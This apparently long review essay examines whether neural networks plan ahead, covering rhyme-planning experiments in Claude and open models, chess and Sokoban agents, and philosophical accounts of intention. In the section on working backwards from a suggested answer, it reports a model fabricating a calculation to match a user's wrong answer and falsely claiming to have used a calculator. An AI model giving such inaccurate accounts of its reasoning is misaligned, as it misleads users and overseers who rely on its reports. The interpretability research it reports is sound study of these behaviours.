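The third step comes from a second graph, which Lindsey and colleagues traced back from the word "like". Without that graph, it would still be possible that the model picked its ending early but didn't use it until the last word. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls it forward planning when a state represents a later word and helps to cause it, and backward planning when that state also shapes the words in between. The couplet seems to involve both.

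Lindsey and colleagues also point out that "rabbit" and "habit" are active together, which suggests that the model holds alternatives and does not merely predict its own output. But they don't show how the model chooses "rabbit" over "habit". It may simply favour the word that goes better with carrots. Planning in the stricter sense would require the model to evaluate each ending by the line it would lead to, and there is less evidence of that here than in the Sokoban agent.

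### Replacing the planned word

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model replaced "like" with a word that suited a line ending in "habit". They then had the model rewrite the whole line 500 times per experiment and found that it restructured the line to reach the new ending.

They also tested whether the position of the change matters. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthened a feature for "green", found in a separate poem, at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. If strengthening "green" only made the model more likely to write "green" next, it should have worked best just before the last word, but it had no effect there. The suppression is weaker evidence, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break, so there was little to suppress elsewhere.

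In the broadest test, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. They don't report how often the model would have used these words without the injection, but few poems on unrelated subjects end a line with "rabbit", so the effect is clearly large.

The researchers supplied the target word themselves, so the 70% figure shows what the model does once a word is present at the line break, not how often it normally plans its rhymes. When they looked for words the model had put there itself, they found them in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, their substitute may lack features for the planned words, or the model may sometimes improvise.

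### Lines that no longer rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues print eight of the successful lines, two for each of four poems, and none rhymes with the line before it. After a first line ending in "light", the model normally finishes with "the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it writes "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it writes about "the path of a lone white rabbit". In a poem about a bot named Claude, the original line says the bot's responses "were never flawed", while the altered line describes a bot "who tried to be helpful and green".

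The model still prepares for most of these endings. It mentions a meadow before "green", and in a poem about books, it makes the pages "hop and bounce" before "rabbit". Three of the four "rabbit" lines also make a comparison with "like a", as the original couplet does. This is good evidence of a content-appropriate effect, because the earlier words change to suit the new ending.

The broken rhymes suggest that the state at the line break sets a target for the line but does not record that the target rhymes. The "green" feature is also active on the word "green" in many other kinds of text, even when it is misspelt, and nothing about the feature refers to the previous line. This is evidence against the view that the injection gives the model a false belief that "green" rhymes with "light". Rhyme seems to matter when the model selects its candidates. Once a candidate is in place, the model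 writes towards it whether or not it rhymes, at least when the injection is strong. This leaves open whether such a target could itself be a belief.

In one of the eight lines, the model wrote "Soft and slow like a timid hare" after the researchers injected "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues list this as a success, although the line doesn't contain the injected word. Perhaps the feature represents the animal as much as the word, which would make the target more like a topic for the end of the line. Including this line among the successes also makes it unclear how strictly the researchers judged success when they calculated the 70%.

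### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In the same paper, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for help with a calculation that includes the cosine of 23423. The model can't work this out directly. The user adds that they did the problem by hand and got 4. In its written reasoning, the model gives the cosine as 0.8 and multiplies it by 5, which produces the user's answer. (The cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.755.)

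The attribution graph indicates that the model got 0.8 by dividing 4 by 5. Features for the suggested "4" and for the coming multiplication by 5 activate a feature for "4 divided by 5 is 0.8", which leads the model to write 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the features for "4", "5" or division by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the answer the user suggested, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one.

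Two other problems serve as comparisons. When the model was asked for the square root of 0.64, it worked out the square root of 64 and gave the correct answer whatever the user suggested. When it was asked for the cosine without a suggested answer, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph contained no sign of a calculation. The model therefore seems to work backwards when it has a target but no way to calculate forwards, although the graph does not show why it uses the user's answer.

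In both the couplet and the cosine problem, a representation of the end makes the model more likely to write an earlier step that leads to it. "Rabbit" leads it to write "like", and 4 leads it to write 0.8. The main difference is that the model produces "rabbit" itself from the sound of the first line, whereas the user writes the 4 in the prompt. The cosine problem is therefore weaker evidence that the model forms a goal of its own.

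The arithmetic example is better evidence that the model uses information about consequences. Multiplying 0.8 by 5 gives 4, and the model reverses this operation to find the number it needs. This resembles a transition model run backwards, a little like the paths that grow from the targets in Sokoban. For the couplet, the corresponding information would be that a comparison is a good way to reach "rabbit". That connection is much looser, since a line can end in "rabbit" in many ways, and the model could have learned it just from how often animals follow "like a".

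### How much depends on a single couplet

Most of the detailed account comes from a single couplet, the one about the carrot. This includes the steps from the rhyme sound to the final word, the effect on "like" and the test of different positions. Taking 500 samples per experiment makes the results for that couplet more precise, but it doesn't show how common the mechanism is. Only the injection test used a random sample of poems. The cosine example is also a single problem, which the researchers varied by changing the suggested answer.

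Lindsey and colleagues chose examples where their method worked. They say attribution graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they call their published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample". They offer these cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist. A few well-tested examples can establish that, but they can't show how often the model uses those mechanisms.

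Outsiders can't check much of this. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, notes that both Claude 3.5 Haiku and the substitute model are proprietary, so nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the position test from start to finish. The original paper also omits its steering strength and baseline probability, which can matter a great deal. In Jacopin's experiments on small open models, the best strength varied from 1 to 25. Injecting a different feature for the same rhyme raised one result from 3.5 times the baseline probability to 33,860 times, but the target word's probability was still below 1%.

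Those experiments found no plan at the line break, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes open models that retrieve the rhyme only near the end of the line. The mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore not be typical.

### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has since repeated part of the study on Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model from 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy recover the original activation.

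For the line break after "grab it", the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions into activations and took the difference, Δ. They then steered the model at the line break only, changing its activation h to

h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h, so that α = 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the activation itself. From that strength upwards, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers.

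This is weaker evidence than the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The clean example the researchers print, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", differs from the original in just two words, so the model changed the ending but barely changed the words leading up to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have made that word more likely.

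They also ran a more exact test, replacing the whole activation at the line break with the one made from the edited description. This had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku it consistently produced "mouse" when they made the replacement at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. A second method therefore supports the original finding, though the same company carried out both studies. The test may have had no effect in Opus 4.6 because the plan is at a different layer or spread over several tokens, or because the reconstructed activation is too inaccurate. The descriptions do get details wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, mentions one that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it.

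No comparable test seems to have been published for the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The group that made the original discovery may not run one soon. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has shifted from decomposing models into components to research with nearer-term uses in safety, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words.

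## How common is such planning in language models, and what else could explain the signs of it?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that decoding a future word from a model does not show that the model planned it. Their example is a model that only ever counts in twos. Because its output is so predictable, a probe could probably read the next few numbers from its activations after it has written "0, 2, 4", but the model need not be planning to reach 10. Much of the earlier evidence for planning in language models consisted of this kind of decoding.

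### Future words in present activations

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the coming text they could recover from the activations at a single position. In GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, they matched the model's own predictions of later tokens with more than 48% accuracy at some layers. They did not call this planning, and a simpler explanation may be that text is full of set phrases. Activations that help the model write "York" after "New" may also indicate that "City" is likely to follow.

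Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, named two ways such information could arise. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something for use at a later position, even though it doesn't help with the next word. With *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps with the next word, and the same information happens to be useful at later positions.

To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues changed the training process. Normally, when a model predicts a word badly, training also adjusts the computation at the earlier positions that the prediction drew on. Wu and colleagues blocked that adjustment, so each position learned only to predict its own next word. A model trained in this *myopic* way can still read its earlier activations, but it hasn't been trained to prepare them for later use.

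They first tried an invented task that rewards preparation. The model reads a list of random numbers, and at some positions it must output

sin(10·xₙ₋₁) + sin(10·xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10·xₙ₋₁₀),

where xₙ is the current number. At the other positions it only has to repeat xₙ. Working out ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer network, but it becomes easy if every position computes its own sine in advance. Normally trained models did this, and their error was at most 0.096, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1.26. Myopic models scored between 0.97 and 1.26.

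On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained models the size of GPT-2 and measured their average prediction error. It was 3.28 with normal training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that could not see earlier words. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which suggests that small models rely mostly on breadcrumbs. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest they tested (2.8 billion weights).

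Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, examined individual features in Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model. (The number in such names is the approximate size in billions of weights.) They removed each feature at one position and calculated

Q = total change in later predictions ÷ change in the next prediction.

A feature with a high Q matters mainly to later words. Rofin and colleagues then trained simple predictors to read tokens up to five places ahead from the same activations. They found that these predictors relied less on high-Q features than on features that served the next word, and they call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

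Their result concerns short distances in general text and doesn't mean that models never prepare. Many of the features with extreme values of Q involved code and other formally structured text. Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny models on children's stories, where myopic training raised the error from 2.53 to 3.29, a far larger gap than in GPT-2. *Internal Planning in Language Models* likewise found that how far ahead models prepare depends on the task. Before producing any output, models trained on strings from an artificial grammar held information mostly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths also held considerable information about later steps.

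A model can prepare for later text without planning it. For example, a model that stores a sine for later has not chosen where its text will end. A plan can also look just like a breadcrumb. If a model represents "accountant" and therefore writes "an" instead of "a", the representation helps with the very next word, so even myopic training would encourage it. Neither myopic training nor Q can therefore show whether a model plans in this sense.

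In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) described information that probes could decode from a model's activations as planning. Using only the activations on the prompt, the probes predicted how long the model's response would be, which characters would appear in a story and which answer it would choose at the end.

Hanna and Ameisen retested the claim about characters. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama 3 8B, an open Meta model that Dong and colleagues had also used, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model where they tried this, the other animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases,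 and the original animal usually stayed the same. The model still had access to the rest of the original prompt, so the choice of animal may depend on several positions. But the sentences also gave little sign of a plan. In one, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage, and the words before "fox" would fit many other animals.

### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans a word only if the same representation both causes the model to write that word later (forward planning) and influences the words leading up to it (backward planning). Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two words later, the forward condition holds. The backward condition probably fails, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

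English articles make a convenient test of planning, since the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word that has not yet appeared. Hanna and Ameisen used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet to generate 458 descriptions, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and checked them by hand. Of these, 105 needed "an" as the next word. They gave all the descriptions to models from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. The two smallest models always chose "a". The 4B and 8B models did better, but only the 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

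Smaller models sometimes failed even when they could produce the right word. When the researchers supplied the correct article, models above 4 billion parameters produced the intended noun more than 80% of the time. In a similar task about how many animals remained after some left, small models could subtract correctly and still write "there are 1 dog".

To see how the larger models succeed, Hanna and Ameisen drew graphs like those Lindsey and colleagues drew for Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the word "is", they found features for "accountant", which activated features that promote "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made the correct article less likely in the "an" cases. Where a model had failed, multiplying these features' activations by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting random features did not help. These changes had little effect when the correct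 article was "a", so the planned noun seems to matter mainly when the model has to overcome its tendency to write "a".

The "accountant" features might raise the probability of "an" directly, because the two words so often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the features again while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of the original effect must pass through intermediate features such as those for "an". The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but this is less plausible for "there is 1 dog", where they found a similar mechanism.

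This is good evidence that a representation of a later word affects the choice of an earlier one. But the later word is only one word ahead, and the mechanism did not extend to every similar task. Models of every size did poorly at choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", and they had few features for the coming noun.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found signs of the same ability in all 23 models they tested, including some with only a billion weights. They asked questions whose answers were nouns such as "eye" or "heart", and averaged a model's activations over the questions for each noun. When they added the difference between two nouns' averages to the activations at one position before the answer, the model became more likely to give the other noun, and the article before it ("a" or "an") changed to match. Their questions were easier because they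 kept only those that at least two of three fairly small models could answer. The results are compatible if small models have a weak version of the mechanism that fails on harder questions.

The steering direction may also have changed the article separately from the noun. Maar and colleagues looked into a related possibility by asking Gemma 3 27B how many keys remain after four of seven are lost. Steering towards "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they typed "is" into the prompt, the model never wrote "1", so the verb alone had not produced the wrong number. However, this question was unusually responsive to steering, which changed the number in at most 9% of cases across the test questions.

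### Does the line come to fit its rhyme?

Couplets require the model to look further ahead, and here the same Qwen3 models showed much less planning. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 opening lines and traced up to 100 of the successful rhymes in each model. The larger models begin the second line with little planning for how it will end. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line end become active and direct attention back to the last word of the first line, which supplies the rhyme sound in time for the final word. When the researchers boosted these features early in the line, most of the models produced the rhyme more than two words too soon.

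Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the features for the rhyme's sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the 14B model normally succeeds at rhyming about 60% of the time. The words before the rhyme changed too, by more than random variation would explain.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the altered words leading up to the rhyme suited the new rhyme better than the original words did. They removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, and had the model complete each while they kept steering it towards the new sound. The model found the new rhyme about equally often from either line, so the altered words were apparently no better as preparation for it. The 14B model did sometimes prepare a short phrase, as when a feature for "night" led it to write "in the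 night".

Maar and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a different test. They removed the last word from the second line of a couplet and had a model complete the line without seeing the first. One such line was "And stood for years, enduring every", which had ended in "trick" to rhyme with "brick". If the earlier words had prepared for the rhyme, a model should tend to restore it even without the first line. All 23 models did so more often than chance. When the researchers steered a model towards another rhyme, its new lines led to that rhyme at nearly the usual rate. With steering towards "-ain", for example, the line quoted above could instead end "enduring sun and rain".

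In Hanna and Ameisen's experiment, the model still had the first line in its context and was being steered towards the new sound. Both influences strongly favoured a rhyme whatever the second line said, so the test might have missed a modest improvement in how well that line led to the rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed those influences, which makes their test more sensitive. But their test may also give a positive result without planning, because "-ight" words such as "night", "light" and "bright" are related in meaning as well as sound. A direction averaged over lines that end in such words might steer the model towards a topic, which would then make those words likely. Running Maar and colleagues' test on lines from Hanna and Ameisen's experiment would help to settle the disagreement.

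These models may also represent only a constraint in advance, such as the need for an "-ight" word, rather than a particular ending. Maar and colleagues could steer towards a family of rhymes far more easily than towards a specific word. When they tried to make a line end in "light" instead of "night", or the reverse, the probability changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

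### What is stored at the line break?

Lindsey and colleagues found the planned word in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for something similar in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion weights.

The first experiments used probes to predict the token eight places ahead. In ordinary text, the probes did no better than guesses based only on how common each token was. In couplets, where the rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break, probes at the line break did far better. They also did much better than probes at the first words of the second line, at least in the largest model of each family. The information is therefore specific to the rhyming task and concentrated around the end of the first line.

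Patching gave very different results. Ma and Rui replaced a model's activations at the line break with those from a run whose first line ended in another sound, such as "fear" instead of "fright". When they patched every layer at once, Gemma 3 27B switched to the other rhyme in 67% of completions. No other model exceeded 7%, with Llama 3.1 70B at 2% and Qwen3 32B at 1%. In those two models, patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme about three quarters of the time.

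Ma and Rui suggest a simple explanation for why the probes succeeded where the patches failed. If the model attends to the preceding word when it processes the line break, the activations there will contain information about that word's sound, whether or not the model later uses the information from that position.

In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word works in the early layers but stops working around layer 30, where patching the line break begins to have an effect. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer from the last word to the line break to five attention heads. Their patching experiments used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the contrast with the other models is very large. Maar and colleagues had found a similar pattern with steering. Changing the last word worked in all 23 models, while changing the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma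 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 2 9B, they also found a feature for words that rhyme with "night". It was active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when no further rhyme was needed.

Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, and their prompts already included the first few words of the second line. Their result for Gemma 3 27B therefore shows forward planning at most. The evidence that the model's earlier words prepare for the rhyme comes from the test in which Maar and colleagues hid the first line.

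### The smallest models

Jacopin focused on models with at most 2.6 billion weights. In one experiment, he injected a word's features at the line break while the model composed the whole next line, much as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit" and "green". The injection had a strong but brief effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples and had no influence on the rhyme. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with the original poem.

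An injection can fail because the researcher picked the wrong features, so Jacopin also ran a patching test that didn't require choosing features. He wrote pairs of poems whose first three lines were identical except for the last word of the third, which set a different rhyme for the fourth. He then copied all the activations at the line break, in every layer, from one poem into the other and let Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching. That difference could easily be chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect a switch in as few as 1.4% of lines. The activations at the line break did differ between the two poems, but that difference had almost no effect on the rhyme.

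Jacopin describes his findings as a limit on where the original result applies, not a refutation of it. He estimates that his models are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and planning may appear only above a certain size. The patching test covers only one model because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on poems of this kind. In an earlier version of the paper, Jacopin concluded that small models improvise their rhymes, but he changed the verdict to "not recovered" after reviewers objected that he had inferred this from an absence of evidence for planning.

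### Why do the results disagree?

The table compares the experiments on couplets. Sizes are in billions of weights.

| Study | Model size | Site tested | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | 0.6–14 (Qwen3) | Last word of first line | Swapping rhyme features | New rhyme about 40% of the time in larger models; earlier words fit it no better |
| Maar and colleagues | 1–32 (23 models) | Last word and line break | Adding the average difference between two rhymes | Last word works in all models, line break clearly in two; earlier words fit the new rhyme |
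| Ma and Rui | 0.6–70 (14 models) | Last word and line break | Patching | Line break changes the rhyme 67% of the time in Gemma 3 27B, at most 7% elsewhere |
| Jacopin | 0.6–2.6 (3 models) | Line break | Injecting a word's features | Often changes the first word of the line, but not the rhyme |
| Jacopin | 2.6 (Gemma 2 2B) | Line break | Patching | New rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without patching |

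Model size explains part of the pattern. Within Gemma 3, patching the line break had almost no effect in the 1B, 4B and 12B models but a large effect in the 27B model. Gemma 2 may cross a similar threshold between the 2B model Jacopin studied and the 9B model that Maar and colleagues could steer. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 70B is more than twice as large as Gemma 3 27B and shows no such effect.

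Some difference in how each family was built or trained must also matter, but nobody has identified it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest one reason planning might be slow to develop. During next-word training, the model always sees the correct earlier words, so it never has to deal with the consequences of writing "a" where it needed "an". Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs would expose it to those consequences and might encourage planning. None of these experiments tests that idea directly, although Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in post-trained models.

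Missed features are a more plausible explanation for some studies' results than for others. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features overlooked many of them. Jacopin searched for features that directly promote a given word, which may not be the ones that represent it in advance. Patching avoids both problems because it copies everything at a position. Patching and steering both show that the line break has little influence in Qwen3 and Llama, so missed features are unlikely to explain that result.

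A plan could still be somewhere else. When Maar and colleagues prevented Gemma 3 27B from attending to just the last word of the first line, or just the line break, it still planned its rhymes well. Its planning became much worse only when they blocked both. Changing one site can therefore have little effect even if the model uses it, because the other supplies the same information. For most models, the obvious alternative site is the last word of the first line, where steering and patching nearly always work.

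However, successful steering at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of a plan. The activations there have to represent the word the model has just read, including its sound. If researchers change "brick" to something that sounds like "rain", the model will rhyme with "rain" even if it doesn't start selecting a rhyme until the end of the second line. Maar and colleagues reason that a predictable effect on the rhyme shows that the earlier position held a planning representation. But the effect would be the same if that position held only a record of the first line, so their case for planning depends on whether the words in between prepare for the rhyme.

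Many of these models may not plan their rhymes at all. For Qwen3, the evidence includes more than experiments that failed to find planning. Hanna and Ameisen found a mechanism that retrieves the rhyme sound late and showed that suppressing it ruins the rhyme. A model with such a mechanism could still prepare slightly for its ending, which might explain why Maar and colleagues' test gave results above chance.

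The evidence of planning would be clearer if a model represented a particular word before starting a line, and replacing that representation changed the rest of the line. Among the open models, Gemma 3 27B comes closest to showing this. Its activations at the line break control the rhyme, and steering them can shift its choice between "light" and "night", but in that experiment Maar and colleagues measured only how the line ended.

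## Is a represented future move or word a belief, an intention or an instruction?

Suppose a language model represents the word "rabbit" before it starts a line, and then writes a line that ends in "rabbit". The representation could be a forecast of how the line will end, which is a kind of belief, or it could be more like an order to end it that way, which is not a belief. A probe could detect either one, and changing either could change the line.

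### The shopper and the detective

In her 1957 book *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. If the shopper's list includes butter and his basket doesn't, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If the detective's list includes butter and the basket doesn't, the mistake is in the list, which the detective can correct, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. A belief succeeds by matching the world, like the detective's list, while a desire or an intention succeeds when the world comes to match it, like the shopper's.

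Michael Smith later proposed to tell beliefs from desires by what happens to them when a person perceives that the world doesn't match them. A belief tends to disappear, while a desire tends to persist and make her try to bring about what she wants. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, object that a belief disappears only if the person trusts her perception. A driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road still believes that the road is dry. We could add that the perception has to convince the person, but then we would be using the idea of belief to explain what a belief is.

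This circularity matters less for a practical test of a network than for a definition. Leela and the Sokoban agent receive the whole board, accurately represented, so a researcher who changes it knows what information the network has. A bigger difficulty is that people also give up intentions when they learn they can't carry them out. When Bush and colleagues built a wall across the Sokoban agent's planned route, the agent found another. A forecast and an intention should both disappear then, so the experiment doesn't show which one the agent had.

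### Intentions as commitments, and as beliefs

An intention is more than a strong desire. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions are commitments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he held that they control what we do, that we tend to keep them without reconsidering, and that we reason from them about how to achieve our ends. Someone who has decided to take the train on Friday stops comparing it with the car, looks up departure times and turns down a lunch that would make her miss the train. Her plan can be partial, so she needn't choose a seat yet, but it should be consistent with her other plans and her beliefs.

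Other philosophers think that an intention is partly a belief about what one will do. Someone who intends to take the train usually says "I am going to take the train", and it would sound odd to add "but I might not". In 1989, David Velleman described intentions as self-fulfilling expectations. The traveller expects to take the train, wants that expectation to come true, and acts so that it does. Kieran Setiya holds that an intention involves a belief about what one is doing or going to do, and that this belief can itself guide action.

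The main objection is that people can intend things they don't believe they will do. Donald Davidson's example is a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He may doubt that he is succeeding, but if he is, he is making ten copies intentionally. Bratman's example is someone who intends to post his bills on the way to work but knows he is forgetful. One reply is that such people only intend to *try*. Setiya's own condition allows for a person who is merely more confident of what he is doing than he would otherwise be (quoted in Sinhababu 2013, *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*).

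Bratman also objected that Velleman's theory covers too much. People expect to do many things they don't intend, such as tripping over a step or mispronouncing a word. If we had a general tendency to make our expectations come true, we would be as strongly motivated to trip as to catch the train.

If Velleman or Setiya is right, a network state that qualifies as an intention already includes a belief, but if Bratman is right, we need separate evidence of the belief.

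### States that describe and direct at once

Some states may have both directions of fit. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives the example of a hen calling her chicks to food. The call both describes a fact, that there is food here, and directs the chicks to come and eat. The chicks probably respond directly, without working out what to do from a belief about food and a desire to eat. Millikan thinks such states are more primitive than beliefs and desires, because a purely descriptive state is useless to an animal that can't combine it with a goal.

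She suggests that human intentions are also of this kind. If a person's brain already contains a representation of what they are going to do that guides their action, they can use it as information when they plan other things, and a second copy would be wasteful. The description and the direction have different contents in the hen's call but the same content in an intention, since what the person is to do is also what they will do.

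Millikan's criteria depend on a state's function, which is roughly the effect that explains why states of its type persist. A state is directive if its function is to get the systems that use it to bring about what it represents. A state is descriptive if the systems that use it can succeed in the normal way only if it is true. A belief that there is an umbrella in the closet helps someone stay dry only if the umbrella is there. In a trained network, the closest thing to such a function is the effect that led training to strengthen the state.

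Philosophers have paid less attention to directive states than to descriptive ones. Ward (2026) points out that their usual examples represent something about the environment, although neuroscientists also study states that don't, such as motor commands.

### Leela's own next move

In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, Leela represents the rook move to h4 that will follow, but this state lacks the persistence of a commitment to play the move. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied receives only the current position, so once Black has taken the knight, Leela has to find the rook move again from the board alone.

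The state doesn't seem to direct the rook move in Millikan's sense either. Training scored Leela's outputs one position at a time, so it strengthened the state's influence only where that improved the output for the current position. The knight sacrifice works only if the rook move would be mate, which suggests that the state is descriptive.

Leela's representation of a future move could describe what Leela *will* do or what it *could* do. In the puzzles that Leela gets wrong, it still represents the third move of the winning line but never starts the line. The representation would then be false as a forecast of Leela's own play, but true as a description of what would be possible after the winning move. This second reading fits both the solved and the unsolved puzzles, and it makes the representation more like a belief about the position than a commitment. However, nobody has shown that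 Leela's activations connect the rook move to the condition that Black first takes the knight.

### The opponent's reply

Leela doesn't choose its opponent's reply, so a state that represents the reply can hardly be an intention or an instruction. If Leela represents the wrong reply, the mistake is in the state, as it is in the detective's list. This makes the state the clearest candidate for a belief, but the evidence that it affects Leela's choice is also the weakest. As a further test, Jenner and colleagues cut the connection that carries information from the third move's target square to the reply's. This had even less effect than cutting the connection to the first move's target.

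The experiments on Leela used chess puzzles with obvious replies, so they were not well suited to finding a belief about how the opponent chooses moves. In the g6 puzzle, taking the knight is Black's only legal move, so Leela could predict it from the rules alone.

Even if researchers found a clear effect, it would still be unclear what the state represents. Leela's input shows which pieces belong to the opponent, but not who the opponent is or how well they play. Leela might therefore represent the *best* reply, which a weak player will not always make. A human player can believe that a particular beginner will miss the best move, but Leela has no information from which to form such a belief.

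### The planned rhyme

The planned rhyme looks like a target, because the model usually writes towards whatever word researchers inject at the line break, even if it doesn't rhyme. But the features don't mark the word as a target. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that features for planned words such as "accountant" seem simply to represent the word, and are not specific to planning. Nothing written on Anscombe's two lists shows which is the shopper's and which is the detective's; they differ in how the two men use them. In the same way, whether the "rabbit" feature is a target depends on where in the text it is active and what later layers do with it.

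Next-word prediction makes the direction of fit harder to identify. During training, the text already exists. If the model predicts "rabbit" at the end of a line that ends in "habit", training adjusts the model, much as the detective corrects his list. When the model writes its own line, there is no existing text to match. Its predictions determine the words, so a state that developed as a forecast can now work as a target.

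A model's representation of a future word resembles Velleman's self-fulfilling expectations, although there is no evidence that the model wants it to come true. Bratman's objection to Velleman may describe language models quite well. A person who expects to mispronounce a word still tries to say it correctly, but a model that has only learned to predict text will tend to write a clumsy line if it expects one. Post-training may weaken this tendency by favouring good answers over likely ones.

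The rhyme is closer to a commitment than Leela's third move is. The activations at the line break stay available while the model writes the rest of the line, and they influence the words it chooses before the rhyme. But features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, so the model had perhaps narrowed its choice of ending without settling on one.

### The Sokoban agent's path

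Taufeeque and colleagues found descriptive channels in the Sokoban agent, which mainly mark the positions of targets, and sometimes of boxes and the agent. Other channels represent only the agent's next action. One group marks this action on the agent's own square, and another spreads it to every square, where the output layers can read it. Changing either group almost always changes the action. These channels have no obvious use except to produce the action, so it makes sense to call them instructions.

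The path channels predict the agent's pushes and also help to cause them, so they serve as both forecast and direction. As in Millikan's account of intention, the two have the same content.

On Millikan's account, the network might also reuse its plan as information, and there is some evidence that it does. The network's second output predicts future reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably does this by counting the active squares in the path channels, which would mean using the plan to estimate how many steps remain. The sealed-corridor experiment is further evidence, because adding one step to the agent's own path led the network to change the box's route.

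The path channels are also the closest of these states to Bratman's commitments. The agent can hold a later push in its long-term channels, which don't take part in the competition between directions, so the earlier push doesn't suppress it.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the values in the path channels to estimates of how good each push is. This is close to Davidson's view that to intend an action is to judge it desirable. Bratman objected that people can choose between two options they know to be equally good. Judging one better would be a mistake, and judging them equal doesn't settle which to take. The Sokoban agent faces this situation in the level with two equally good routes, and it settles on one because its weights happen to favour "down" slightly over "right". The route that remains ends up with a higher value than the one that disappears, though it is no better, so by then the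 value reflects a choice as well as an evaluation.

### Does the agent know what a push does?

Every plan the Sokoban agent makes relies on the fact that a pushed box moves one square. This part of its transition model is in the weights, and no activation seems to represent it as a general rule, so it is unclear whether the agent believes it.

Daniel Dennett discussed a similar case in 1978. The designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful for predicting how the program would play, but no part of the program contained anything like that rule.

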